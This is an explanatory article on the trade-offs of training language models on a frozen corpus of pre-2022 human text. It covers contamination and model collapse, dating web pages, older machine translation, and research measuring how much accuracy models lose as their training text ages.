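# The Costs of Relying on Human Text from Before Large Language Models

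## What a frozen pre-LLM corpus is and the argument for relying on one

A frozen corpus contains only text written before a fixed date, though its keepers may still add older writing to it. Some researchers want the developers of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to keep such a corpus and train on it. They usually set the date at or near 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Text from before that day is called pre-LLM text. The name is inexact, because OpenAI had already released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Many writers say "pre-2022" instead, which, taken literally, also excludes the first eleven months of 2022.

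In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous corpus from the tokens before it, by adjusting its internal numbers. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 156 billion tokens in C4, a cleaned set of 365 million English web documents. C4 was made from the April 2019 snapshot by Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that copies a large sample of the public web about once a month. Because pretraining cannot teach a model what the corpus lacks, every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends.

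The proposal to stop at 2022 is a response to concern about contamination, which here means machine-written text in a corpus meant to be human. (Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for test questions that have leaked into training data.) If each generation of models trains on the output of the last, rare content disappears first and general quality then declines. Researchers call this model collapse. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues illustrate it in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* with an example about hats. Suppose that one person in a hundred wears a red hat and everyone else wears a blue one. A sample of twenty people has about an 82 percent chance (0.99 to the twentieth power) of containing no red hats, and a model that learns from such a sample may never mention one. If the model's output then reduces the share of red hats on the web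 to half a percent, the next sample of twenty has about a 90 percent chance of containing none.

### Steel from before the bomb

A clean reserve of text is usually compared to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after those explosions the air carried radioactive particles, some of which ended up in the metal. The contamination hardly matters in a bridge, but it does in instruments that count very faint radiation, so their builders looked for older steel and found much of it in warships. Rajiv Pant, a former technology chief at two large American newspapers, gives the example of the battleship USS Indiana, whose hull provided steel for a shielded room in Richland, Washington, for measuring radioactivity inside the human body.

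According to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025), the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald drew the parallel with training data on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT appeared. *The Low-Background Steel of AI* (Rickard, 2023) made the same comparison the following June, and added that people paid to label data by hand on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were already using language models to do the work. The programmer John Graham-Cumming had opened a website called Low-background Steel in March 2023, though he didn't describe it on his blog until June 2025. The site lists sources of text, images and video from before the spread of generative AI, including an August 2022 copy of Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, and the Arctic Code Vault. For the vault, the software host GitHub copied its public code in 2020 and stored it on film in a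 disused mine on Svalbard.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s, has the largest collection, with more than a trillion copies. In *Epochs of contamination*, Swan compares it to low-background steel and calls certified digital content from before 2022 "quite precious", while granting that it "contains a lot of crap".

### The argument in five premises

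Burden and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, give the fullest statement of the case for old text, in the course of arguing that the law should widen access to it. Laid out step by step, the case for *relying* on a frozen corpus needs five premises:

1. Machines now write much of the new text that appears.
2. Training on that text harms later models.
3. Nobody can reliably remove it from a corpus.
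4. Text from before late 2022 is free of it.
5. That older text is enough for what models must learn.

Burden and colleagues make all, or nearly all, of the first four points. They expect most of the internet to become contaminated soon, consider present methods of detecting and removing AI text "not very effective", and hold that anyone who collected data before 2022 has a "nearly guaranteed" clean set. Maurice Chiodo, one of the group, told the technology site The Register that everything before the date is "safe, fine, clean" and everything after it is "dirty", as quoted in Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet*. In the same interview, he said it was unclear how far model collapse will be a problem, but that if it becomes one, cleaning up will be "prohibitively expensive, probably impossible". The case for using older data is therefore partly a precaution against a harm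 of unknown size.

Hardly anyone defends the fifth premise, that a model could learn everything it needs from text that stops in 2022. Burden and colleagues do not claim this, and their legal proposals do not depend on it. Without it, though, the first four premises show only that old text is worth preserving and sharing, a conclusion Pant reaches on other grounds, such as the needs of historians and linguists. A developer could accept all the claims about contamination and still have to train on text from 2026 because the model's job requires it. The case for relying on old text instead of new also fails if new text turns out to be mostly human, harmless or easy to clean, or if old text turns out to be impure or insufficient.

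The sections below test these premises, starting here with the claim that text from before late 2022 is free of machine writing. To rely on that claim, we must be able to tell which text is old enough, and people must have written that text.

### Writing, stamp and capture

A web page can have several dates, including the day someone wrote its text, the date stamp shown on the page or stored in its code, and the day an archive captured it. Text must exist before an archive can capture it, so if an archive copied a page on 1 March 2021, every word in that copy dates from that day or earlier. The capture date does not show how much earlier the text was written. A page captured in 2024 may hold text from 2024 or from 1998. The page's owner can set the stamp to any date, so it can fall before or after either of the other two.

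Few web pages carry a date stamp. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, and found a publication date in the code of only about 10 to 15 percent of them. Burden and colleagues point out that a page's owner can easily change the stamp. More often, probably, the owner updates the page and leaves the old date.

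In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this spoils a search by date. For 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, they searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before the day each question opened. A language model then checked the pages for information from after that day. It found some in 46 to 48 percent of the pages for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, and in 27 to 28 percent for questions from 2025. The difference is consistent with pages picking up more changes the longer they stay online. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, had entries running through 2023. An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it reported a missile launch in December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland's entry into NATO in 2023.

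The figure of nearly half should not be applied to the web at large. The searches covered subjects in the news, where pages change often, and the model that judged the pages gave exactly the same score for the severity of a leak as humans did in only 76 percent of the documents that people checked. Later information is also not necessarily machine-written; a person may well have added the line about Finland. Still, the result is a serious problem for the easy way of building a frozen corpus, which is to crawl today's web and keep whatever bears a date before December 2022. That method would include a page still dated 2019 that its owner rewrote with a chatbot in 2025.

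The page's owner cannot change the archived copy from 2019, and later edits to the live page do not affect it. This is why a capture by an independent archive is the strongest guarantee of age that web text can have, and why El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped snapshots for their own purpose, although they did not test any. The guarantee depends on the archive's own records being sound. A cryptographic signature on the file makes later tampering detectable, but Pant notes that it cannot make the record's assertions true.

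Capture dates have errors, but most of them do not let new text into a frozen corpus. Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of the text in C4 from the date the Internet Archive first recorded each page's address, because the true date of writing is "often impossible to obtain". In a sample of a million addresses, 92 percent dated by this measure from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail going back ten to twenty years before the crawl. However, the Internet Archive had recorded only about 65 percent of C4's addresses, and it sometimes reached a page many months after its creation. A late capture makes old text look newer than it is, and a page with no capture is left out, so both problems exclude human writing. New text can get in if the first capture of an address is used to date the words that now stand there. The archive may have saved a page in 2012 that its owner replaced in 2024, and only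 the words in the saved copy are certain to date from 2012 or earlier.

Captures also contain a great deal of text written long before the capture date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. They call the month a model predicts best its effective cutoff, to distinguish it from the cutoff its developers report. The training data of the open RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet these models did best on versions from the middle of 2019. This was because the web crawls in the training set had brought in older versions of Wikipedia articles. More than 80 percent of the set's Wikipedia documents were older versions, many of them duplicates that the developers' cleaning had failed to catch. Models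 trained on another collection, the Pile, closely matched the date of its Wikipedia copy because its makers had included that copy three times.

Discarding every crawl made after November 2022 also discards human text that was written before then but crawled later. And a model trained on a corpus that closes in late 2022 may well reflect the world of some years earlier, unless its developers give the most recent text extra weight.

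Text from outside the web can sometimes be dated by better evidence than a web capture. A book printed in 1950 and scanned in 2026 fails any test based on the date of the digital file, but it is still pre-LLM text, and its age can be confirmed from printed copies and library catalogues. A frozen corpus can therefore still grow a little. However, the scanning software's transcription, which is what enters the corpus, may not match the book exactly. Such software misspells some words and misses others, as Dodge and colleagues note of the scanned patents in C4. If the software of 2026 uses a language model to guess smudged words, it may make fewer errors, but the model will have supplied some of the words.

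### Machine text older than ChatGPT

The date of a pre-LLM corpus shows that the text is old, but not that people wrote all of it. Free machine translation has been available online since late 1997, and in June 2015 the Associated Press described the corporate-earnings reports it was producing automatically. The argument about contamination is also older than the comparison with steel. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, most of them at Google, made it about machine translation in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011). They warned that machine output would "contaminate the pool of naturally generated human data", and that a system that learned from the web would then reinforce its own earlier errors.

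Google trained its translator on pairs of web pages that seemed to have the same content in two languages. The researchers searched the code of these pages for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. They found them in 50.6 percent of the paired pages in Tagalog and English, 44.5 percent in Hindi and English, and 41.9 percent in Galician and English, though these figures don't cover everything online in those languages. To help Google recognise its own translations, they proposed adding a hidden mark. When the translator had several almost equally good versions of a sentence, it would use a secret function to turn the words of each version into ones and zeros, and favour versions with many ones. A document with far too many ones to be chance was probably Google's own work, and Google could leave it out of the next round of training. The mark can't identify output from anyone else's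 translator, or machine translations that were already on the web.

The broadest measurement for the years just before ChatGPT comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020, and grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations. They found that 57.1 percent of the sentences belonged to groups spanning three or more languages. Translation quality fell as groups covered more languages, from an average of 74.5 on an automatic scale for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. The researchers take this as strong evidence of machine translation, though it is indirect. A sample of the widely translated English sentences came mostly from low-quality advice articles, on topics such as being taken seriously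 at work or owning a first boat, that were apparently produced for advertising revenue and then translated in bulk.

The 57.1 percent is a share of the sentences that have a translation, and only 9.4 percent of the English sentences in the crawls had one. The bulk translation seems to go from English into other languages, so it affects English text less than text in smaller languages. For those smaller languages, Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text, in crawls that ended almost three years before ChatGPT. The premise that people wrote the older text is therefore false for these languages, and closing the corpus at 2022 does little to fix the problem.

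English corpora also contained machine-generated text, sometimes from unexpected sources. Google Patents, which uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English, supplied more tokens to C4 than any other website. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English. That figure is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because some applicants file an English version themselves.

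Text from language models proper is harder to trace in this period. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) ran a detector of GPT-2's writing over 500 million English pages from Common Crawl and found a burst of suspicious pages at the beginning of 2019. They suggest better text generators as a possible cause. GPT-2 can hardly be the main one, since OpenAI announced it only that February and held back the full version until November. When the researchers read the pages with the highest scores, they found what looked like machine translations, shops selling essays to students, strings of keywords meant for search engines, and pornographic sites padded with hidden nonsense. Much of this bad text was no doubt generated automatically, but a high score does not prove that a language model wrote the page.

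By 2021 GPT-3 was on sale to software developers, and some of its output must have reached the public web. The best evidence that the amount was small comes from Pew Research Center, which used a far more recent detector. The detector's freely available version flagged around 1 percent of pages in the 2021 and 2022 crawls, while the maker's stronger commercial version gave very low figures for the early crawls. Pew therefore warns against treating the 1 percent as a meaningful amount of AI writing and attributes it largely to the detector mistaking human text for AI writing. The detector looks for the style of language models, so it is probably of little use for identifying the translations of 2015.

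The premise therefore holds for English, in a weaker form. A corpus of English pages captured before 30 November 2022 contains very little text from large language models. It does contain other machine-generated text, and the cutoff date filters out none of it. A page translated by software in 2021 counts as pre-LLM text by definition, and so does a product review GPT-3 wrote that year.

How much this matters depends on why one wants human text. Pant points out that calling writing contaminated requires naming a defect, and that a machine's involvement is not a defect by itself. A model may still learn some chemistry from a clumsily translated patent. If the worry is that models will train on other models' output, old machine translation is an example, but developers have lived with it for years. The models that made ChatGPT possible learned from a web full of it. Any damage it does is therefore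 already part of the standard against which people judge newer data. One can expect a frozen corpus to be no worse than that standard, but not to be purely human writing. Anyone who wants something closer to purely human writing has to filter the old text too, and Thompson and colleagues suggest treating sentences that appear in many languages as suspect.

### Where the steel comparison breaks down

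A laboratory can measure the radioactivity of a steel plate to decide whether it is usable, whatever the plate's history. The date the steel was made is only indirect evidence of the same thing. Text has no equivalent test, so its date is most of the evidence that a language model didn't write it.

The larger difference is that the steel shortage behind the metaphor was mostly temporary. Most above-ground nuclear testing stopped after a 1963 treaty, and the particles in the air decayed. According to Quartz's *The search for a clean slate*, atmospheric radiation from the tests has fallen by roughly 95 percent from its peak that year, and shipwreck steel has lost value as a result. Scientists also found ways to make some instruments work despite slight interference from their own parts. Manufacturers can even make low-background steel to order. Pant cites PandaX-II, a physics detector described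 in 2016, whose pressure vessel was made from newly produced stainless steel. Machine-written pages, by contrast, do not decay, and more are still being made. But people also still write, and there is plenty of human text from 2026 for anyone who can identify it.

Text can be copied without being used up, but a frozen corpus goes out of date because the world it describes keeps changing. The August 2022 copy of Wikipedia in Graham-Cumming's catalogue still has Elizabeth II as the British monarch. She died that September, so the copy was out of date before ChatGPT was released. Steel from the USS Indiana, by contrast, shields a room as well today as it did when the room was new, and lead from Roman shipwrecks is better for being old. It is still in demand because freshly mined lead is always slightly radioactive, while the Roman lead has had two thousand years to lose its radioactivity.

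## How much accuracy models lose as their training text ages

Most sentences in the August 2022 copy of Wikipedia are still true, so a model trained on it would still be of some use today, though somewhat worse than a model trained on newer text. Researchers have spent several years measuring the difference. They call the gap in time between a model's training text and the text it is used on "temporal misalignment". For a developer who uses no training text from after November 2022, that gap had reached four years by the end of November 2026 and is still growing.

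### Excess loss

At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. Let L(s,t) be the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. On its own, L(2016, 2022) cannot show ageing, because the text of 2022 may be harder or easier to predict for any model. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, therefore subtract the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

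ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

They call this the excess loss. It is zero when the two years match, and it isolates the effect of age only if both models have the same size and amount of training.

Loss in nats is easier to interpret when converted to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. An excess loss of ΔL multiplies perplexity by e^ΔL, so an excess of 0.05 nats multiplies it by about 1.05. A model that was in effect choosing among 20 tokens would then be choosing among 21.

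An average increase in loss of 0.05 nats per token could come from much larger increases on a few tokens. Suppose that one token in a hundred accounts for the whole increase. The loss on each of those tokens is then 5 nats higher, which means that the old model gives the right token about 1/150 of the probability that the up-to-date model gives it. The two models predict the other 99 tokens equally well. The old model would still handle ordinary prose nearly as well as the up-to-date one, but it would be nearly useless at predicting the name of a new prime minister.

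### Tasks first, then pretraining

The earlier work mostly measured performance at tasks. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) separately for each of eight tasks, using labelled examples from a single period each time, and then tested it on text from other periods. They fitted a line to the scores to estimate how many points, out of 100, were lost for each year between the training and test text. The loss was 7.72 points a year for guessing a politician's party from a tweet, 5.46 for guessing which of three outlets had published a news article, and only 0.26 for guessing the star rating of a Yelp review.

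The party task shows why the comparison with an up-to-date model matters. GPT-2 fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a fall of 43 points. But a version fine-tuned on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on that year's tweets, so about 13 points of the fall came from the 2020 tweets being harder to classify and about 30 from the age of the training examples. Even those 30 points may not all reflect changes in language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model that had learned to favour "Republican" would lose points in 2020 even if politicians' writing had not changed.

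In these main experiments the labelled examples aged while GPT-2's pretraining text stayed the same, so they don't measure the effect of an old pretraining corpus. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, varied the age of both. They pretrained four models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned every model on each available year of data from five of the earlier tasks. A year's gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered scores by 2.84 points on average, and a year's gap between the pretraining text and the test lowered them by 0.41.

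The smaller loss is the relevant one for a frozen corpus, because it measures the effect of old pretraining that remained after fine-tuning on plenty of labelled examples from the right year. If this loss added up evenly, pretraining text that was four years old would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points, less than fine-tuning on examples that were one year old. Accuracy also fell more steeply when the test data came from after the pretraining year than when it came from before.

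Longpre and colleagues also found that a model with only 20 million parameters lost just 0.08 points a year, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to time because a very small one may lack the capacity to pick up subtle signs of it. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, especially when one is so small. But other research suggests that greater size does not solve the problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites 2021 work by Lazaridou and others in which making models larger did not by itself repair the loss on later text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports that the makers of the FreshBench test found that newer and more capable models often declined faster on questions about the future.

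In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned T5, a family of language models from Google, on single years of text. Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the gap between the training and test years grew. They also fine-tuned 58 models on one month of news each, from 2012 to 2016, and tested every model on every month. Each model did best on its own month, but it also did relatively well on the same month in other years, presumably because holidays and sports seasons recur annually.

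The effect of older training text was small for yearly news text. A model fine-tuned on the first year of the data had an average perplexity of 13.92 on the years between the first and last, compared with 13.65 for models fine-tuned on the matching year, an excess loss of about 0.02 nats. For news summaries, the model from the last year did worse on the years in between than the model from the first year, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

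### One model for each year of the web

Thomas and colleagues published the most systematic test of pretraining text in October 2026. They used three collections, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which different teams had filtered from Common Crawl in different ways. The collections begin in 2013 and end in 2025, 2022 and 2024 respectively. Thomas and colleagues pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection, using 8.2 billion tokens per model. That is about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computing power. They kept the architecture and training settings the same for all the models, then tested them on 67 million tokens from each year.

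In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were close together, and it grew smoothly as they moved apart. For a given pair of years, excess loss was higher when the model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than the other way around. This higher loss always applies to a model trained on a frozen corpus, because people use the model after the corpus is frozen.

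These results confirm the gradual decline that Luu's, Longpre's and Nylund's groups each found, and the asymmetry that Longpre's group reported, for models pretrained from scratch. They don't settle whether larger models lose more, because all the models were the same size, and they can't show the monthly cycle, because there was only one model per year.

To test whether developers should drop old text altogether, the researchers also compared models pretrained on all text up to a given year with models pretrained on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the following year's web pages and biomedical papers, but they had no clear advantage on scientific papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post articles before publication. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping old text but using it less often as it ages, which requires newer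 text to take its place.

The most useful figures on the size of the loss come from Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*. Their set-up is also closer to the position of a developer with a frozen corpus, who would train on everything up to the cutoff rather than on a single year. They sorted 114 Common Crawl snapshots by month, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models from scratch with cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff. They then measured how much worse each model predicted later text than the final model did. The table gives the averages for models with 3 billion parameters.

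| Text from after the model's cutoff | Extra loss in nats | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016 | 0.196 | 22% higher |
| General web pages | 0.163 | 18% higher |
| Answers on Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 0.146 | 16% higher |
| News sites | 0.107 | 11% higher |
| Wikipedia pages in the crawls | 0.066 | 7% higher |
| Documentation for NumPy, an older programming library | 0.015 | 2% higher |
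| Answers on a mathematics forum | −0.022 | 2% lower |

These figures differ slightly from excess losses as defined above, because the final model had trained on all the months, including the test month and those after it, and on more tokens than the earlier models. Even on months within or just after their training period, the earlier models had a loss 0.037 nats higher than the final model's on general web pages. Age itself therefore accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.163 nats, or a rise of about 13 percent in perplexity. The averages cover gaps of up to eleven years, but the typical gap for web pages is four or five years, close to the present age of a corpus that ends in 2022.

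The differences between the rows matter more than any one value. On answers from the mathematics forum, the old models were slightly better than the final one, and Li and colleagues found that crawls from before 2016 were the most useful for that forum. The old models lost the most accuracy on documentation for a young and changing piece of software. A developer who wants help with algebra could probably use a model trained on a frozen corpus, but one who wants PyTorch code would get worse results straight away.

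In an earlier workshop version of *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2024) tested existing models trained on text from before 2023, almost the same cutoff as the frozen corpus. The models' perplexity on nouns was up to 45 percent higher in Wikipedia articles from 2024 than in articles from before 2023. The 45 percent is the worst case, and some of the difference may come from the newer articles being harder, because the comparison is between different articles. The increase is still much larger than the 7 percent for all the words on Wikipedia pages, as one would expect if ageing mainly affects a few words, such as names.

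### How much of the gap is age

Some of the measured gap comes from changes in which websites were crawled rather than in how people write. In 2017 Common Crawl widened its coverage by adding pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu that year and tripled in the other two collections, and Thomas and colleagues found their sharpest yearly change in subject matter at the same point. A model trained on the 2015 crawl and tested on the 2018 crawl is therefore tested on kinds of sites that were missing from its training text.

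The news and Wikipedia rows in the table partly control for the changing mix of sites, because each covers roughly one kind of site. The gap is smaller in these rows than for general web pages, so the changing mix presumably explains some of the gap on general web pages. But a gap remains in both rows, so the wider crawl cannot explain all of it.

Machine-written text makes excess loss harder to interpret for the most recent years. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector over FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability of AI writing was flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards, as did the frequency of "delve" and three other expressions that chatbots favour. A model trained on the 2019 crawl has higher excess loss on the 2024 crawl partly because it has not learned this style, which a model trained on 2024 text has. This is not a drawback for developers who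 want a frozen corpus, since the purpose of the freeze is to keep chatbot style out. For test years after 2022, excess loss therefore probably overstates what a developer gives up by freezing the corpus.

AI writing does not explain all of the ageing. DCLM-Baseline ends in 2022, before there was much AI writing, yet models trained on it similarly lost accuracy as the distance in time grew. The other changes that Thomas and colleagues tracked, including those in the mix of subjects and parts of speech, also began long before ChatGPT. By one measure of meaning, a single collection drifted over the years by about as much as DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC differed in 2013.

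Another flaw in the data has the opposite effect. These collections date each page by the year it was crawled, but much of the writing is older. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) lists eight open models whose effective cutoffs fall between 6 and 48 months before their data end. A test set from the 2024 crawl therefore contains many pages from earlier years, which an old model predicts well. The old model's loss on text written in 2024 is probably larger than the published figures. The same flaw may produce some of the asymmetry, since only the newer crawl can contain text from both periods.

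Pretraining a separate model for every year is affordable only if the models are small, and 411 million parameters is tiny by the standards of commercial systems. When Li and colleagues repeated their test at two sizes, the extra loss on future web pages was 0.154 nats at 1 billion parameters and 0.163 at 3 billion, so tripling the size did not shrink the gap. Applying this result to models hundreds of times larger is an extrapolation, though nothing in these experiments suggests that the gap would close.

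### Predicting text and doing a task

People mostly ask models to answer questions and rarely to predict web pages, and scores on such tasks do not consistently rise or fall with the age of the text. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without web access, on answering questions about news articles and on matching citations in scientific papers to the right sources. Both versions did better on questions about newer articles but worse on citations in newer papers.

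Neither trend is good evidence about ageing. The news questions come from articles published between 2007 and 2020, years before GPT-5.6 appeared, so the improvement cannot show how well it answers questions about events after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that models legitimately have more information about times close to their cutoff, which may fully explain the improvement. In the citation exercise, the model had to choose from the works that the paper itself cited, so if reference lists have grown since 2012, the task has become harder for every model. A single model's scores on items from different years mix the effect of its training text's age with the effect of the items' difficulty. Excess loss avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same text.

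Even a drop in accuracy just after the cutoff can depend on how the questions are worded. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems sorted by release date, models had done worse on problems released after their cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the same problems, and the drop effectively disappeared.

Models trained on older text score only slightly lower on tests of general ability. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. The 2013 model averaged 39.4 across seven common tests, and the 2024 model averaged 41.8. Li and colleagues found a similar difference on a set of 22 general tasks, where a model trained only on the May 2013 crawl scored 48.5 and one trained on all the crawls up to July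 2024, with twice as many tokens, scored 50.6.

A difference of two points over eleven years is probably good news for anyone using a frozen corpus to teach models skills such as following instructions, but Yan's seven tests could hardly have shown a large loss of knowledge. One of them, MMLU, consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing would earn about 25 percent. The 2013 model scored 23.1 and the 2024 model 23.7, so both had learned too little for the age of their text to matter much. Most of the other tests cover common sense and school science, which barely changed between 2013 and 2024.

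Older training text also lowers accuracy on tasks that depend on current information. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to name the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability, using the same number of labelled examples either from the latest year alone or from all the years so far. Using only the latest year's examples raised accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities by an average of 2.63 percentage points. As with Luu's tasks, this measures the effect of the age of the labelled examples, not of the pretraining text, but the age of the pretraining text probably matters for such a subject too. Nylund's group found much larger differences on the party task. On the years between the first and last, the model fine-tuned on the first year scored 69 out of 100, while the models fine-tuned on the matching years scored 83. The same kind of mismatch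 had raised perplexity on news by only 2 percent.

The age of the test matters as well as the age of the model. Thomas and colleagues tried to choose between a model trained on all the text and one trained on only the last five years of it. When they tested the models on the latest year's text, they picked the better one for the following year 97 percent of the time. When they used five-year-old web text, they were right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. A developer who checks a frozen corpus only against old tests could therefore conclude that it has hardly aged.

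## Knowledge of later events and whether it can be added afterwards

A model trained on a frozen corpus falls short on recent material in three ways. It has no facts about later events, such as the result of the 2024 American election. It has no skill in subjects that did not yet exist, such as a programming library first released in 2025. It also repeats statements that were right in 2022 but have since been corrected. These outdated statements are the hardest of the three problems to notice. A model that lacks a fact may answer "I don't know", but when asked about medical advice that has since been withdrawn, it can draw a confident, well-referenced answer from the corpus.

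### Models whose text ends in 1930 or 1913

The effects of a four-year gap are easy to confuse with other effects, so models with a gap of about a century provide a clearer test. Researchers train these models from scratch on old text, because instructing a modern model to disregard later events works badly. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 on 900 historical events that it could date correctly. The model was told to assume a knowledge cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years before it, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72 percent of the time with a plain instruction and just under 90 percent of the time with the best prompt.

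*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes what was then the largest model trained only on historical text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The text stops at the end of 1930 because later works were still in copyright in the United States.

To see how well talkie anticipates the later world, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured the model's surprise at each. Surprise is the loss of the previous section in different units. One adds up −ln p over all the tokens of the description, divides by ln 2 to turn nats into bits, and divides again by the number of bytes, which in English is roughly the number of letters and spaces:

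bits per byte = (sum of −ln p) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Each additional bit of surprisal halves the probability that the model gave the text. Measuring surprisal per byte instead of per token makes it fair to compare models that split words into tokens differently. Talkie's surprisal increased for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) give exact figures for a different list of events, 2,344 since 1700 taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. Talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.605 on later ones, while TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 and 1.604. For a description of 60 bytes, or about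 ten words, Talkie's difference comes to 28 bits, which means it gives the description of a later event about one 270-millionth of the probability it gives an equally long description of an earlier one.

Llama 3.1, whose training text ends in 2023, served as a comparison. Its surprise was 42 percent higher on the 38 events after that date than on earlier ones, almost exactly the same increase as talkie's. The sample is small, and without a newer model for comparison, we can't tell whether descriptions of these events are simply harder to predict. But the result is consistent with the idea that a model predicts facts from the year after its cutoff no better than facts from much later years.

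### How much else the old models lack

To measure how much worse talkie is at other tasks, which its surprise at later events does not show, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin". The twin has the same design and used the same amount of computation, but it learned from FineWeb, the web collection from which FineWeb-Edu was selected. It did better on standard tests on average, though the two models were close in basic language understanding and in handling numbers. The twin's lead was in tests of knowledge, and that lead shrank by roughly half when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930.

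They suspect that the rest comes from a different mix of subjects and from errors in the scanned text. These errors are severe. In a scanned copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software transcribed "Emerald City" as "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of pre-1931 texts learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

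This handicap comes from the use of printed sources rather than from their age. Most of the text in a corpus that closes in 2022 was digital from the start, and it covers much the same range of subjects as newer web text. A 2022 cutoff should therefore mostly eliminate the half of the gap that remained after the anachronistic questions were removed. The half due to those questions remains in principle, but the corpus would lack four years of subjects instead of ninety-six.

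TypewriterLM was trained on about a fifth as much text as talkie, with 2.6 passes through that text. Luo and colleagues compared the two with ordinary models on ARC, a set of school science questions with easy and hard versions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
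|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 or earlier | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 or earlier | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

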